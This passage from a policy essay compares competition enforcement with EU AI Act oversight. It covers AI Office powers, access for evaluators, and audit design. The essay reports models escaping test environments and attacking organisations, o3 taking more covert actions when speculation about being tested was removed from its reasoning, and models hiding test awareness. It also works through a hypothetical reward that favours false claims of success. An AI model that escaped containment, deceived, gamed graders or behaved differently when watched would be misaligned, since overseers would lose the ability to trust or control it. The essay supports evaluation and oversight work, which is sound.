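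The AI Office can demand documents. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can also evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can then ask for anything from measures that reduce a risk to withdrawing the model from the market.

These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The same maximum applies to refusing access to a model. Under the DMA, the maximum is 1% for refusing access to an algorithm and 10% for breaking the main rules. Judging by the maximum fines alone, a firm with something serious to hide has more reason to refuse access under the DMA than under Article 101.

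The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access can include source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the evaluators' work. This should help keep the test questions secret, since a provider that saw them could train its next model to pass.

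Providers can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, as in an antitrust case. Article 93 doesn't mention a monitoring trustee, but the Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### The first cases

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal technical dialogues with providers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

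Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are testing the law. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's first requests to leading providers cover security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

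Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said it had only requested information so far and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but some lawyers doubt this. The British fair ranking duty has a similar gap, because it exempts small experiments before launch. But a small ranking experiment can do only limited damage, while an AI agent that escapes a test can harm people who have never used the product.

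The AI Office may also have too few people. In the months before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, summarised in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

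### What access auditors need

Most outside testing of AI models still depends on the developer's permission. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for these models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means. The Commission's regulation is more specific but applies to the Commission's own evaluations, not to those that developers arrange.

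Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains why asking a model questions is not enough. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own evaluators unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

| Access | What it lets an evaluator do |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Count how often the model misbehaves in a test |
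| The model's written reasoning | See whether the model mentions that it may be in a test |
| Editing that reasoning | Remove the mention and see whether the behaviour changes |
| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it answers | Look for signs that never appear in the reasoning |
| A version with weaker safety training | Look for tendencies that the training suppresses |

An inspector of Amazon's Buy Box needs something similar to what the third row describes, because reversing an offer's Prime status also requires changing an input inside the system.

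*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in more established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

Outside evaluators can get deeper access by working inside the company for an extended period. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a white paper from the research institute GovAI, recommends that developers start arranging this now. The evaluators would examine at least how well models are aligned, how the company monitors the AI agents working within it, and what permissions those agents have. The AI Office plans a workshop on the idea in January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, open questions include what evaluators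 may publish and when a provider may redact or delay it.

Competition cases suggest that those questions should be settled before the work begins. In Britain, the authority will decide how much of Google's compliance report the public sees. If an AI developer made that decision, an evaluator embedded in the company could find a serious problem and be unable to tell anyone outside it.

Embedded evaluators also raise the same independence problem as Amazon's trustee. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. But the people who know most about testing these models have often worked for the companies that make them. Apollo, for example, reports that it has worked with all the leading developers on pre-release tests. A rule strict enough to stop a developer's regular contractor from judging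 its model could also exclude the most experienced evaluators.

### Stated and effective goals

An AI model's effective objective can differ from its stated one for the same reasons that a ranking system's can. A developer may say it wants honest answers but reward answers that users like. Company records can reveal the difference, especially when the two goals conflict.

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot. People return more often to the first version, but it agrees with their mistakes in 12% of test conversations, compared with 5% for the second. If the developer releases the first version, the decision says more about its priorities than a published promise of honesty does. An overseer should therefore ask for the test results of rejected versions as well as those of the released model. (One such decision proves little, since the first version may have been better in other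 ways. The Korean court's warning about picking five changes out of dozens applies here too.)

The gap can also be deeper in an AI model than it usually is in a ranking. Apollo warns that safety training can stop a model from expressing an unwanted goal without removing it. Such a model would pass many behavioral tests but might still act on the goal in untested circumstances.

### When an input hides the bias

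Amazon's assumed rating of 100% has a close parallel in AI training. Suppose a developer trains a model to write software and scores each answer from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and honesty, weighted equally. An automated grader checks honesty, but it can't verify whether the model ran the tests it reports running, and it gives full marks when it can't check a statement. The numbers below are invented.

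| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that it could not run the tests | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Falsely claims success, with honesty checked | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Falsely claims success, with honesty assumed | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Training rewards the false claim because the grader can't check it, even though honesty counts for half the score. If the grader could check, the honest answer would easily score higher. An overseer who read only the scoring formula would conclude that the developer took honesty seriously, and the developer might think so too.

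To find the problem, the overseer has to trace the honesty score to its source, as the Commission did with Amazon's ratings, and compare it with another record of what happened. In this example, that record is the computer's log, which would show whether the tests ran. Annex XI's documentation of data and design choices could help the overseer know where to look, but the overseer would still have to check a sample of the scores.

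### When an update outdates the finding

Developers change AI models often. Besides retraining a model, they can change its standing instructions, the tools it can use or the filters on its answers. An evaluation of the model alone would miss those other changes, just as an inspection of Amazon's weights would miss a new eligibility rule.

Suppose a developer releases a new version every 60 days and an audit takes 42. If the audit starts on the day of release, its report will describe the current version for only 18 days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment partly for this reason, so that evaluators can track changes and check whether the developer has fixed earlier problems.

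An overseer could also borrow two less demanding checks that would suit Google's ranking. It could run a fixed set of tests on every version and examine a random sample of minor changes. It would have to keep some of the tests secret, or the developer could train the model to pass them.

### No rival offer to compare

The similarities between competition regulation and AI oversight do not extend to the benchmark. Regulators can use a matched comparison because a rival's similar offer shows what equal treatment would look like, but most of what an AI model does has no such counterpart.

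Suppose one version of a model refuses 98% of dangerous chemistry questions and 10% of legitimate ones, while another refuses 93% and 2%. An overseer cannot tell from any matched comparison which version is better, because that depends on how much harm could come from answering the dangerous questions and from refusing the legitimate ones. Comparing models from different developers would show which is stricter, but all of them might be too strict or too lax.

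Some conduct does have a natural benchmark. A model should not lie about its work, so the target rate of lying is close to zero. If a developer's chatbot recommends the developer's own products, an inspector can swap the product names and ask again to see whether the recommendation changes, as with airline flights. Competition authorities' tests should work best on commercial bias like this, which is a real concern but a small part of AI safety.

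### Rules that nobody wrote

A firm can usually explain a rule that its engineers set by hand. Someone at Amazon entered 100%, and the company could change it. When a model learns a behaviour from millions of examples, its developer can describe the training but often can't say which part caused the behaviour, and has no single number to correct.

This also makes an order harder to write. A firm can follow "Stop assuming a perfect rating" in a day, but "Stop deceiving users" leaves the developer to find a method, which may only teach the model to deceive less obviously. The RealPage judgment offers a possible alternative, because an inspector can check whether a firm has obeyed its limits on training without understanding everything the models have learned. An overseer of AI systems could similarly ban a particular training signal, such as scores from a grader that gives full marks to answers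 it can't check. The ban might not stop the behaviour, but the overseer could at least verify compliance.

Modern ranking systems also use learned models, so they differ less from AI systems than they first appear to. Two experts disagreed about which input mattered most in Trivago's ranking, even with its weights available. The Competition and Markets Authority seems to expect Google to explain the purpose of a learned ranking model like BERT, not each of its weights. AI developers could meet the same standard by explaining why they retrained a model and which test results persuaded them to release it. Such an explanation would not be enough to predict how the model would behave in a new situation, and that limitation matters more for an AI agent with access to a company's computers than for a list of links.

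### Models that recognise a test

A ranking formula normally gives the same result whether a shopper or an inspector runs the search, unless engineers have built it to do otherwise. An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody designed it to.

In a project with OpenAI, Apollo measured the effect by testing o3, an older OpenAI model, for covert actions, such as hiding information that mattered to the task. When the researchers removed speculation about being in a test from the model's reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such speculation, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test would therefore have shown little more than half the rate of covert actions found without the speculation.

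Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in the internal activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview and found them at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned a test at a rate of only 0.8%. The activation measurements are uncertain, since a pattern may not mean exactly what researchers think it does. But they suggest that a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

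The o3 experiment has the same logic as swapping airline names on a reservation screen, since the researchers changed one thing and observed the result. It is a matched comparison of the model with itself, and it doesn't need a rival. It does need access that most outside evaluators lack. (Apollo sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in wider access, but the figures support its argument.)

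Evaluators could also rerun real conversations or tasks from a model's ordinary use, much as an inspector can rerun past Buy Box selections. Real conversations and tasks should look less like tests because they weren't written as tests. Evaluators would have to protect users' privacy, and dangerous situations may be too rare in the records to study.

### AI-generated answers in search

Competition oversight and AI oversight overlap in Google's AI-generated search answers. The British fair ranking duty covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google announced in May 2026 that it would build more AI agents into Search, and the Competition and Markets Authority expects the duty to apply to further AI features of this kind.

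An inspector could test the answers by swapping names. Suppose a hotel question leads the system to two pages, one from Google and one from a rival, and the answer cites Google's page first in 60% of 200 runs. (The question needs many runs because the answers vary.) The inspector then swaps the two companies' names on copies of the pages and runs it another 200 times. If only the content mattered, Google's name would now come first in about 40% of runs. If it still comes first in 60%, the name is making the difference. Chance alone would typically move the difference between the two sets of runs by only about 5 percentage points:

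√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049

The gap between 60% and 40% is about four times as large, so the inspector could be fairly confident that the name mattered, but not that Google had intended the effect. The model might have learned from the web that Google's service is popular, and researchers have found a bias towards popular brands in AI search. It is unclear whether a preference that nobody chose would count as a ranking criterion under the British duty. If it didn't, Google could keep an advantage that it would have to remove from a hand-written formula.

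Another difficulty is that the text of an AI answer can influence users' choices, while the duty applies to the search results within the answer, such as its links. If an answer lists three hotel sites in a fair order but describes Google's as the easiest to use, the order may comply even though the description sends most people to Google's site. An agent that books a hotel for the user may not show a list at all. The inspector would then have to ask why the agent chose one offer, as with the Buy Box.

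The European Commission left AI-generated answers out of its July 2026 decision on Google Search, but PPC Land argues that it could apply the same reasoning to them. The courts may disagree. In a case about an AI Overview, a Frankfurt court interpreted the Digital Markets Act's concept of a separate product narrowly, though it acknowledged that the status of such summaries was unresolved.

The AI Act fills only part of this gap. The AI Office enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on harmful practices for AI built into the largest search engines. The Office could probably act if an AI answer manipulated people harmfully, but not merely because the answer put Google's hotel service first.

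### Acting before the harm

Competition remedies are arguably a poor model for AI safety, because they mostly act after the harm and protect rival businesses. In the Google Shopping case, the order to stop came nine years after the conduct began. Damages can partly make up for lost traffic, but no payment could make up for a pandemic that a model helped someone start.

Leicht argues in *Send them in* that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, so the critical moment for a government to intervene may come long before release. Leicht therefore wants outsiders permanently inside AI companies, with access to internal messages, logs and executives. Leicht doesn't discuss competition law, but if the argument is right, an order about a deployed product would come too late to affect those decisions.

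The objection about rivals seems weaker. Tracing a score to its source or rerunning a system with one input changed works the same way whoever the law protects. Rivals also help an authority by noticing problems, as the airlines did with reservation screens. AI oversight needs a substitute for them, since people may never find out that a chatbot misled them. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models. Of the people who might use these channels, employees are probably the best placed to notice a problem before release.

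Newer rules let regulators act sooner, without waiting for harm. Under the DMA, the Commission didn't have to prove that Google had hurt anyone. The AI Act goes further. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law.

This answers the objection in law more than in practice. The DMA case against Google still took more than two years, and Google's services kept their advantage throughout. About five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. It may not need emergency measures if the companies have already fixed the problem, but it can't know that without checking. It began making formal requests only after the companies' voluntary documents proved insufficient.
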